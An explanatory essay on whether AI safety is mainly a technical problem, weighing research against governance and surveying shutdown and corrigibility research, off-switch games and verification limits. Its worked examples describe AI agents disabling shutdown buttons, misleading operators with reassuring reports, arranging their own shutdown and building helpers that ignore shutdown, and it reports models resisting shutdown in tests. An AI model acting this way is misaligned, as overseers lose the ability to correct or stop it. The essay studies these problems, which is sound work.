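# Is AI Safety at Bottom a Technical Problem, and What Would That Mean for Governance?

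## The claim and the three things it can mean

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system pursuing aims nobody wanted it to have. Much of the field's attention goes to systems that do not exist yet, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people in the field believe that the obstacle to building such a system safely is a set of unsolved technical, mathematical and philosophical problems, which no protest, pledge or treaty can solve. Some of them conclude that people who want to help should do research, and that campaigns and laws are mostly a distraction. The argument matters to donors deciding where to send money and to young researchers choosing careers. It combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are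 false.

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, or some better-justified target. Suppose a telephone company wants customers to get help quickly, so it trains a customer-service bot to keep calls short. If the bot learns to hang up on anyone with a hard question, it will score very well but be misaligned, because those customers get no help. *Technical work* is research on how to build, understand or test AI systems so that they are safe, including mathematical and philosophical research for that purpose. An engineer who devises a test that catches the bot hanging up before customers use it is doing technical work. *Governance work* is the effort to change what people and institutions do about AI, through laws, treaties, advocacy, protest and company commitments. One such commitment is a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy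 tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A regulator who forbids the company to use the bot until it passes the engineer's test is doing governance work, and so are customers who picket the head office.

Some researchers use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system is *trying* to do what its operator wants. By that definition, a bot that tries to help but quotes last year's prices is aligned but mistaken. The definition also excludes other safety measures, such as isolating a system from the outside world.

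### The claim as its proponents put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the bleakest version of the claim in April 2022. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that he expected no one else to solve it in time. Getting people to listen would not be enough, he argued, because this "isn't primarily a social-political problem". He predicted that even if DeepMind and Anthropic heeded the warning and held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would cause the catastrophe instead, perhaps a year later. He published this on April Fools' Day, and some readers wondered whether he meant it. A colleague answered, with his approval, that only the headline and one reply near the end were jokes.

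Yudkowsky also imagined a warning from inside a laboratory. Researchers who study the inner workings of a trained model find signs that it might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do, but the researchers have no answer, because knowing how to detect such a plan is not enough to build a system without one. The managers carry on, partly because the evidence is uncertain and partly because competitors are close behind.

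The missing answer in that story is a technical gap, but the decision to carry on is a different kind of failure. Managers who had no close rivals, or who were legally required to stop, could switch the project off even if they had no idea how to repair it. The forecast about Facebook is likewise pessimistic because of a lack of coordination, which is a social problem. It is a good reason to think that persuading two laboratories would not be enough, but it doesn't cover the case where all of them stop. Yudkowsky, who later called for law to halt development, did not treat coordination as worthless even in 2022. He named it alongside technical solutions as something a serious civilisation would attempt, and he judged every effort by how much it improved humanity's odds of survival.

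A blunter objection, aimed at protest in particular, comes from the online discussion that followed, where readers argued over whether to warn the public more loudly, and whom to reach. One commenter granted that it is possible to fill a street with people chanting slogans, but was not sure how this "solves technical problems". Another reader suggested that someone able to solve alignment may never have heard of it, and that publicity could reach them. The reply was that earlier publicity had not clearly done more good than harm, and that if more of it speeds up the building of unsafe AI, the researchers already at work have less time. On either view, public pressure changes the conditions under which technical work happens.

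### Diagnosis, necessity, priority

The *diagnosis* is that the main obstacle to safe advanced AI is unsolved technical, mathematical and philosophical problems. The stronger *necessity claim* is that nobody can build advanced AI safely until someone solves these problems. The *priority claim* is that extra effort should therefore go to technical work rather than governance work. People often argue for the diagnosis and then talk as though they had established the priority claim.

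A medical example shows how the diagnosis can be true while the necessity claim is false. Suppose a new disease appears and no cure exists. The diagnosis is true here because the main obstacle to recovery is a gap in biology, and passing a law cannot create a drug. But many patients can recover before researchers find one, because nurses can keep them alive with fluids and oxygen while their immune systems clear the infection.

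For AI, the counterpart of fluids and oxygen would be measures that keep an unaligned system harmless, such as cutting it off from the internet, monitoring it and giving it only narrow jobs. It is doubtful that such measures would contain a superintelligence, and many who accept the diagnosis think they would not. But that conclusion doesn't follow from the diagnosis alone and needs a separate argument about how well containment works.

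Now suppose the disease kills everyone who catches it unless a drug is found to cure it. The counterpart of the necessity claim is then true, and the laboratory might be the right place for the next million pounds. But a quarantine protects people who have not caught the disease and gives the laboratory more time. A tight enough quarantine would end the disease without the drug. If the laboratory already has all the staff and equipment it can use, the quarantine may be a much better use of the money. And once a drug exists, somebody still has to get it into clinics, including those whose directors doubt that the disease is real.

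The necessity claim describes only what happens if someone builds advanced AI before anyone has solved the problems, and governance work can affect whether that happens. The quarantine analogy makes this work look easier in one respect, because hardly anyone hopes to profit from catching a disease. Companies and governments expect to profit from building advanced AI, so restrictions have to hold against people with strong reasons to break them. The analogy also makes governance look harder in another respect, because a virus spreads without anyone's decision, while people build AI on purpose.

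Getting from necessity to priority takes extra premises, and they concern effort and time:

- An additional researcher must improve the outlook by more than an additional lawyer or campaigner would.
- Governance work must be unable to do much to lengthen *the window*, the time left before someone can build a system so dangerous that nobody could undo its failure.
- *Adoption*, meaning that everyone able to build such a system uses a safety solution once it exists, must come about without much help from governance.

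Yudkowsky's forecast about the laboratories supports the premise about the window, and the forecast may be right. But it is about how companies behave, and no theorem about alignment is relevant to that.

The priority claim can also be right for one person and wrong as general advice. A gifted logician who dislikes committee work should probably do logic, but we can infer little from that about what a foundation should fund next.

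### The case for coordination

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay shared its pessimism about research but drew the opposite conclusion. If alignment looks impossible even with thirty years and enormous funding, the reader argued, then even a very difficult law looks easy by comparison. The reader guessed that policy had a better than 50 per cent chance of succeeding if people tried it seriously. The reasoning is better than the estimate, because the harder the technical problem is, the stronger the reason not to build the AI. Anyone who fully accepts the diagnosis and the necessity claim therefore appears to have an excellent argument for a ban.

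The strongest version of the case starts from the claim that the technical problem is urgent only if the world insists on building superintelligence. Few companies can do serious work towards it, inspectors can find them, and they have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Their researchers are mostly well paid and respected, and many would comply voluntarily. On this view, if the states that host these companies agreed to stop this work, nobody would need to solve the problem soon, or ever if the agreement lasted. Even an agreement that some violated would help, since each year of delay is another year for research on the problem.

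Much of the disagreement is about cost. Another participant in the same discussion estimated that if a project of this kind costs more than a billion dollars, fewer than twenty Western companies might be able to attempt it, and a government could plausibly supervise them. The same person expected regulation to fail if the necessary computing cost less than a hundred million dollars. These are rough numbers from an informal exchange. Someone who expects the cost of building a dangerous system to fall quickly has reason to doubt that any stop would last, whereas a safety method that works would remain effective as computer chips got cheaper.

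Yudkowsky responded to the proposal by challenging its supporters to first win a ban on gain-of-function research (laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous), which he considered a much easier case. He thought they would either learn something useful or lose their optimism sooner. The challenge is reasonable, and it is about politics. By this point in the argument, both sides accept that the technical problem is very hard, and they disagree about what governments can achieve.

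Almost nobody in this dispute believes that a march or a pledge can substitute for research. *thoughts on the pause ai protest*, a participant's account of a march that began outside OpenAI's headquarters, estimates the crowd at about 300, and probably between 200 and 500. It also estimates that about half the placards were in the colours of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. One of them read "just don't build AGI until there's expert consensus it won't cause human extinction". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) That is a demand that companies wait for experts to establish safety. Roughly another third of the placards came from a campaign called Pull the Plug, whose slogan has no such condition, so some of the marchers may have wanted a permanent stop, which would remove the need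 for the research. The remark about chanting is therefore true, but it doesn't address what these marchers were asking for.

### What "technical" covers

The diagnosis names technical, mathematical and philosophical problems in one breath, although quite different evidence supports each part.

Some of the problems are engineering problems. Training adjusts a system until its outputs score well, but the score doesn't show why the system produced them. A friendly system and one that has only learned to look friendly can earn the same score, and may behave differently only in situations unlike those in training. This was one of the difficulties Yudkowsky had in mind in 2022. A system is *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them, and making a system corrigible is partly a problem of this kind. Researchers can study such problems directly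 by training a system, putting it in an unfamiliar situation and watching what it does.

A mathematical claim needs a different kind of support. Researchers often model an agent as maximizing the average value of a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and then work out what such an agent would do. They also study *verification*, which means showing by proof or exhaustive check that a system meets a stated requirement, and *composition*, the question of whether a property that holds for each part also holds for the whole. A proof or counterexample settles a question within a model, but whether the model fits real systems remains open. A proof that no method can work would strongly support the necessity claim, and would be an even stronger reason not to build. That nobody has found a method so far is much weaker evidence, since it may only mean that few people have looked.

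Philosophical problems, such as what a system should aim at, have no agreed test of success. The main evidence that they are unsolved is that thoughtful people still disagree about them. Waiting for solutions could mean waiting forever, and whose values should count is partly a choice that some institution has to make. Technical work and governance work are therefore hard to separate on these problems.

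The word "alignment" has a similar range of meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three uses of it in machine learning research. On the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task its developers intend. On the second, it is aligned if its use in society does not create or worsen harmful trends, such as the spread of misinformation. The third concerns takeover, and on this use a system is aligned if it does not steer the world towards outcomes that people would reject. Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict and that technical-sounding language conceals disagreements about values. In their example, a researcher worried about misinformation will welcome work that makes chatbots invent fewer falsehoods, while one worried about takeover may object because it makes systems more competent without making their aims any safer. They derive this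 conflict from the two sets of worries and do not measure how large it is in practice. They also warn against confusing distinctions of scientific scope with distinctions of policy, and inferring a priority from a diagnosis is a confusion of that sort.

Yudkowsky's 2022 claim is about takeover. Evidence that chatbots follow instructions better than they used to is evidence of progress on alignment in the task sense. It bears on his claim only if the methods behind that progress would also work on a system able to deceive its testers.

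## Why it is hard to build a system that is both capable and correctable

People who cannot say exactly what an AI system should aim at might settle for one that lets them correct it when it goes wrong. This property, called corrigibility, is appealing because it seems to require much less than a full account of human values. It is also a closely studied example of a pattern on which the diagnosis relies, in which engineers may know how to achieve several properties separately but not together.

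A weak system is correctable without anyone trying. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't stop them, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down. Correction becomes harder when a system pursues a goal, knows about its off-switch and can interfere with it. A machine that is off can't finish its job, so almost any job gives it a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death. Words like "know" and "prefer" are shorthand here for how a system behaves.

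### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described four marks of a corrigible system. It tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and ideally helps with them. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. And it preserves its programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds other systems. To get a problem small enough for mathematics, they then narrowed the question to a shutdown button and asked for a utility function under which an agent would:

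- shut down when someone presses the button;
- have no incentive to stop anyone pressing it;
- have no incentive to press it, or to get someone else to press it;
- build helpers and successors only if they obey the button too;
- otherwise do its normal job as well as it can.

A system that does nothing meets the first four requirements, and an agent that pursues only its assigned task meets the fifth, but it is hard to build a system that meets all five.

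Suppose a company has an AI agent move its customer records to a new database overnight. The agent scores 10 points if it finishes the job and 0 if it is shut down. There is a 30 per cent chance that an engineer will press the shutdown button before the agent finishes. If the agent leaves the button alone, its average score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the button, it loses 1 point for the time this takes but is certain to finish, so it scores 9. An agent that maximizes its average score will therefore disable the button.

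Soares and colleagues think that penalizing the agent for touching the button is the wrong approach, because the agent still gains whenever the engineer decides not to press it. The penalty only pushes the agent towards methods that the programmers' definition of tampering doesn't cover, such as a reassuring but misleading progress report. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would prefer a design in which the agent gains nothing from tampering.

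### Making shutdown worth the right amount

One way to remove the incentive is to reward the agent for shutting down. This table shows its average score for three possible shutdown rewards, assuming it can also press the button itself, which lowers its score by 1.

| Value of shutdown | 0 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 7 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button | −1 | 9 | 11 |

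If shutdown is worth 10, the agent gets the same value whether or not the engineer presses the button, so it has no reason to give up any value to disable it. If shutdown is worth 12, the agent presses the button itself and does not move the records. An agent that couldn't reach the button might be worse because, as Soares and colleagues point out, it could deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would want to shut it down.

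The designers have some room for error in this example. If the agent loses 1 unit of value by tampering, any shutdown value between about 6.7 and 11.4 will keep it from interfering. If it loses only 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable agent will usually lose less by tampering, so the designers have to set the shutdown value more precisely. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give up some value to prevent a button press if the shutdown value is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

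A fixed payment also goes out of date. If the company decides that finishing is worth 50, a payment of 10 for shutdown is suddenly much too small. *Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, adjusts the payment automatically. Write *N* for the normal utility function, *S* for a utility function that rewards shutting down safely, and *a* for what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The agent then maximizes *U*, where

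*U* = *N*, if nobody presses the button

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*), if somebody does

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

E means the average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term of *f* gives the agent the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed, and the second subtracts the score it expects from the shutdown itself. In the database example, *f* is 10 − 0 = 10. Whatever the agent does, its expected score is the same with a press as without one, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, and it shuts down when somebody does press.

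The timing of the calculation matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that calculates the compensating reward only once the agent is in a situation where someone can press the button. Such an agent may still gain by avoiding those situations.

Even in the better version, the agent won't keep shutdown working if doing so interferes even slightly with its normal job. Suppose the button's wire is fraying. The agent expects 10 if it ignores the wire and 9.9 if it fixes it, so it ignores the wire. The same applies to anything it builds. Suppose it writes helper programs to copy the records, and making them obey the shutdown order would again leave it expecting 9.9 instead of 10. The programmers foresee this and set *S* to −1,000 for any shutdown in which the helpers keep running. But *f* subtracts the expected value of *S*, so it rises from 10 to 1,010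 and cancels the punishment exactly. Soares and colleagues prove that no punishment in *S*, however large, will make the agent do its normal job even slightly worse to ensure that its helpers obey, so this version fails the fourth requirement.

They also found that the agent can have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose *N* gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average of *N* given no press would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin is still just as likely to land tails. In the database example, the agent would arrange its own shutdown whenever the move went badly.

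Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about consequences might fix the coin problem, but the helper problem looked harder because indifference depends on the cancellation. Later researchers have made progress on the helper problem. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe *causal indifference*, which removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction but still gives it reason to be ready to follow the instruction and to avoid building helpers that would ignore it. They also report that no algorithm at the time satisfied all of the 2015 criteria. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims a method that can be applied to any goal and meets every requirement except the one about helpers, which an extension addresses.

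These proposals also need someone to define a safe shutdown. An agent that stops partway through moving records between two databases might leave half of them in each, but if it is allowed to tidy up first, it could use that permission to keep running. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a definition, and admit that this is unrealistic.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

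Under utility indifference, the agent learns nothing from a button press about whether its plan was good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that treats the press as information. The robot aims to benefit a particular human but isn't sure what would benefit her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

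Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone because doing so serves its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

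But people make mistakes. If she errs at rate *e*, she blocks some good actions and permits some bad ones, and waiting yields 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 0.4, this falls to 2 and the robot no longer gains by asking her. More generally, if the robot assigns probability *p* to the action being good, acting yields 20*p* − 10 and waiting yields 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better than acting only when *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers to her as long as it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

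Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. They also derive a formula for cases where the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (how closely her decisions follow the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

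The main objection is that the robot has less reason to defer to a human as it becomes more certain of what she wants, and it stops deferring once it has learned all it can about her wishes. If it is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, it waits for her approval only if she errs less than one time in a hundred. Once it is completely sure, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and any chance of human error is a reason to disable its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch.

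Even a machine that has learned all our wishes may still need an off switch, because a human may know something about the world that it doesn't. But the case that worries people is a machine that is certain and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, and who expect it to stop if they complain. The agent is uncertain only about questions the programmers left open, such as which drugs people find most satisfying. It would learn about those, but it would still resist being switched off, because its instructions give it no reason to treat a complaint as evidence that the instructions themselves are wrong.

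I think the objection shows that we can't rely on deference as a permanent safeguard, though the result is still useful for machines that have a lot to learn.

The model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the robot each know things that the other doesn't. They found that giving the human more information can make the robot defer less, even though both want the same outcome. The approach also starts with a robot that already aims to benefit humans, and *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that building one is itself a difficult open problem.

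### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2024) examines how far the difficulty extends beyond agents with utility functions, and proves three theorems about agents that meet a list of fairly innocent-looking conditions. For example, the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and the agent predicts its own later choices and plans accordingly.

The first theorem is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Suppose the database agent is exactly indifferent between stopping at noon with 500 records moved and stopping at midnight with 800. If the midnight option gains one record, the agent will prefer midnight. Ordinary events make small changes like this all the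 time, so the agent's indifference is unlikely to last. The third theorem is that an agent that cares enough about later steps will accept losses now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so each condition is a possible place to look for a solution. In 2024 Thornley could not find a condition that engineers could clearly train a useful agent to break and that would clearly help if broken. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) chooses *completeness*, which roughly means that when two options are evenly matched, a small improvement to either one always settles the choice.

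People often break this condition. Someone torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter may still be torn if the carpentry job pays fifty pounds more. Thornley proposes an agent that has the same kind of gap in its preferences between any two futures in which it is shut down at different times. If both futures end at midnight, it reliably picks the one in which more records are moved. If one ends at noon and the other at midnight, it chooses at random, however many records are moved in each.

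Real choices are usually between gambles, since an action changes the chances of an early or late shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind maximizes its expected utility while ignoring how likely an early or late shutdown is. For the database agent, disabling the button lowers its utility by 1 whether the night ends early or late. The only benefit is a better chance of a late ending, which the agent ignores, so it leaves the button alone. This holds even if the agent's goals are bad, as in Thornley's example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

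By the same reasoning, this agent won't repair a frayed wire, because it would lose 0.1 by doing so whether the night ends early or late. The agent would cut the wire if it gained 0.1 by doing so. Thornley deliberately limits the proposal to shutdown, leaving out the wider requirements about repairs, modification and successors. The proposal is meant to be a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give a system the right goals and also fail to give it a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

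Philosophers commonly worry that a clever trader can exploit such gaps in an agent's preferences, leading it through a series of swaps until it has paid for something it could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but for engineering purposes it only has to be possible.

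The proposal's main practical advantage is that developers can train for it. In training, an agent receives less reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen, and it can't see or remember its earlier choices. A fixed policy would keep repeating itself, so the best policy is to choose lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested this on simple agents that move around a grid. The agents learned to pursue their goals effectively within each length and to choose randomly between lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to language models. These experiments support the claim that developers can train agents to choose randomly, but they are much weaker evidence that a highly capable agent would decline to protect itself, because that also depends on the proof's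 other conditions.

### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps utility functions but uses five of them in strict order of priority. From highest to lowest, the agent should wait for approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do its task well. In a related talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (2025), Nayebi explains that the list is short because the work of bringing agents into agreement grows with the number of tasks and agents, which makes a few values that people can easily agree on a better target than all of human ethics.

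The paper first shows that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment that contains an off action, a way for the agent to replace its own reward with a larger one, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as good.

Ranking avoids the problem by giving the higher values so much weight that the lower ones can't outweigh them. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and +10, and the weights, from the top, are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +43 and acting without it scores −43, a difference of 86. Honesty, side effects and the task can together change the total by at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, such an agent also leaves the switch working, tells no lies and keeps side effects as small as possible. If the values are learned imperfectly, the chance of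 a failure grows at most in proportion to the errors.

Some of this safety comes from the rules of the game. The system goes off when either player chooses "off", so an agent that has asked for approval cannot ignore the answer. Nayebi proves that a perfectly corrigible system can still do harm on average. The guarantee of benefit assumes that the human switches the system off whenever, given her information, acting would be worse than stopping. The honesty value depends only on whether each statement is true, so an assistant could mislead her by carefully selecting true statements.

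The extension to many rounds, which covers helpers by having them inherit the same five values, needs a very demanding condition. It depends on the *discount factor*, γ, which is how much the agent values the next step compared with the present one. Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while *M* is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values the next step at less than a ninth of the present one, and the step after that at less than an eighty-first. Larger gaps between the weights, which Nayebi suggests for patient agents, don't help here because *M* grows with them. As stated, the theorem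 covers only extremely short-sighted agents, which fits Thornley's result that patience and shutdownability conflict.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes something similar, framed as duties. Its agent would rather nobody pressed the button, but has a duty not to interfere and another to comply. The paper acknowledges that the agent would then look for loopholes in its duties, so developers would have to specify them precisely and train the agent properly to follow them. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection to penalties. Nayebi's ranking stops the agent from trading safety for a better score on the task, but it can't correct a mistake in the definition of safety.

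### From ideal agents to trained networks

Nobody writes a utility function into a large neural network, and a trained network may pursue different goals in different conversations. Theorems about perfectly consistent agents may therefore not apply to it.

The case for applying theorems about shutdown to real AI systems is that they rely on features developers are trying to produce. Companies want agents that distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, plan over long periods and get around obstacles. Thornley's theorems require only that the agent behaves as if it had certain preferences, whatever is happening inside it. Another argument counts reward functions. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some situation the agent could keep returning to makes staying on better. If there are many such situations, each reward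 function that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour staying on. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to extend this argument to the goals that training might produce.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes an earlier argument of this type, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It objects that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how the agent will behave. Most rearrangements of a kind person's values might produce a thief, but that doesn't make her likely to steal. Training doesn't pick goals at random, and developers can select against resistance to shutdown. The paper also objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't amount to a tendency to pursue catastrophic goals, and that feasible technical solutions would remove the threat.

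*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the requirements in the 2015 shutdown problem. It would require a system, in specified circumstances, to comply with shutdown requests and not try to prevent them, but it drops the rule against causing them. The paper would allow an agent to encourage people to shut it down if it notices that its next action would lead to catastrophe. This seems right, and it suggests that some of the 2015 problem's difficulty comes from requiring neutrality where people would want good judgement.

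The gap between theory and practice weakens the solutions as much as the warnings. A developer who can't write a utility function into a network can't write in the compensation *f*(*a*) either, or guarantee that a robot is uncertain in the right way. Nayebi argues that developers could approximate the five values with existing tools, such as tests of factual accuracy for honesty, and that the rest is ordinary machine-learning work, gathering data and checking that the results generalize. But the proofs put a limit on the largest error in any possible history, whereas an ordinary test measures average error on its examples. A network can do well on average but fail badly in rare situations, and a capable agent may seek out those situations if doing so raises its score. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can check every possible agent for violations.

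Thornley's proposal is less exposed to this problem because it defines preference by behaviour that researchers can observe. Researchers will need experiments to find out whether that behaviour lasts as systems become more capable. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online summary by Cullen and colleagues, reports that leading models have already resisted shutdown in several artificial test settings, but describes today's agents as too weak to be an immediate threat. These results show that trained networks can resist shutdown, but not that they do so for the reasons given in the theorems.

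This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because capable people have worked on a simple version of the problem for more than a decade, and each solution leaves out a requirement or depends on a condition that may not hold. It is weaker evidence for the necessity claim. The impossibility results apply only to agents that meet their conditions, and Thornley and Nayebi both made progress by dropping one of those conditions.

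Making a system correctable may also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Thornley argues that if the best agent researchers can build shuts down reliably but does little else well, some developers may choose to build useful agents that do not shut down reliably.

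## What can be proved about one AI system, and about many

Nayebi's proof that no general procedure can check every possible agent for violations belongs to a family of results that goes back to Alan Turing in the 1930s. These results rule out less than they seem to, even though they look like the best possible support for the diagnosis, since nobody can have solved a provably unsolvable problem.

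### Why no checker works for every program

Suppose a program checks each even number from 4 upwards until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, then opens the valves of a chemical plant. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. The program is dangerous if and only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could tell whether the program is safe could settle the conjecture.

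A safety checker that worked for every program would have to answer every question of the form "does this program ever stop?" Turing proved that no program can do this. If a perfect stopping-checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way. Determining whether any given program stops is called the *halting problem*. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem like this one *undecidable* because no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

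Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting problem to AI. They imagined a function that returns "true" exactly when running a given program on a given input would harm people. They then constructed HaltHarm, a program that runs any program it is given and then carries out a harmful action. They assumed that the program it runs is isolated from the world and harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when that program stops. Any program that could compute the function would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

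To get from programs to superintelligence, they also assumed that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that it has at least one harmful action available that takes finite time. They concluded that containment is incomputable, where containment means a strategy that stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The result depends on the requirement to let the machine act when there is no such reason. A guard who allows only what he can prove harmless will block some harmless actions, but if his proofs are right he never allows a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but under their theorem all of those errors could be harmless actions wrongly blocked.

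*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that engineers only have to judge the programs they write, not arbitrary ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but anyone can learn to prove Pythagoras' theorem. Work on very small programs supports the objection. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early draft of the paper CSER was answering, mentioned about 40 tiny programs that seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining program of that size with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem of deciding whether a program halts is undecidable.

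Alfonseca and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that designers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is right in principle but demanding in practice, because many of today's AI agents write and run code. Designers could instead impose a time limit. Verifying a program that must stop within an hour doesn't require solving the halting problem, and the difficulty becomes how much computation the verification takes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes how this computation grows for small neural networks that repeatedly take their own output as input. With a tight limit on the number of rounds, verification is about as hard as solving a puzzle whose solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. It gets far harder with a looser limit and becomes undecidable with no limit.

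### What a checker has to give up

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a procedure for verifying alignment can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A *sound* procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a *complete* one never rejects an aligned system, and a *tractable* one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

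| Property given up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | An exact solver | May take exponentially long |
| Completeness | A fast method that proves bounds over a limited range of inputs | Some aligned systems get no certificate |
| Soundness | A pass mark on a benchmark | Some misaligned systems pass |

One of the argument's two assumptions is that the systems include neural networks large enough to express any computable function over bounded inputs. It follows that checking them is NP-hard, so no method is quick in every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable. Agarwal notes that deployed language models don't strictly belong to that class, because they have limited memory and numerical precision. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,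 Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly finds that checking a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can be intractable.

The other assumption is that alignment depends on behaviour over the whole range of inputs, so that an aligned and a misaligned system can agree on any finite list of tests. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same nine answers whether the threshold is 0.04 or 0.06. A sound tester, meaning one who never passes a misaligned system, must therefore fail both. In general, *n* tests can leave a sound tester rejecting aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine tests.

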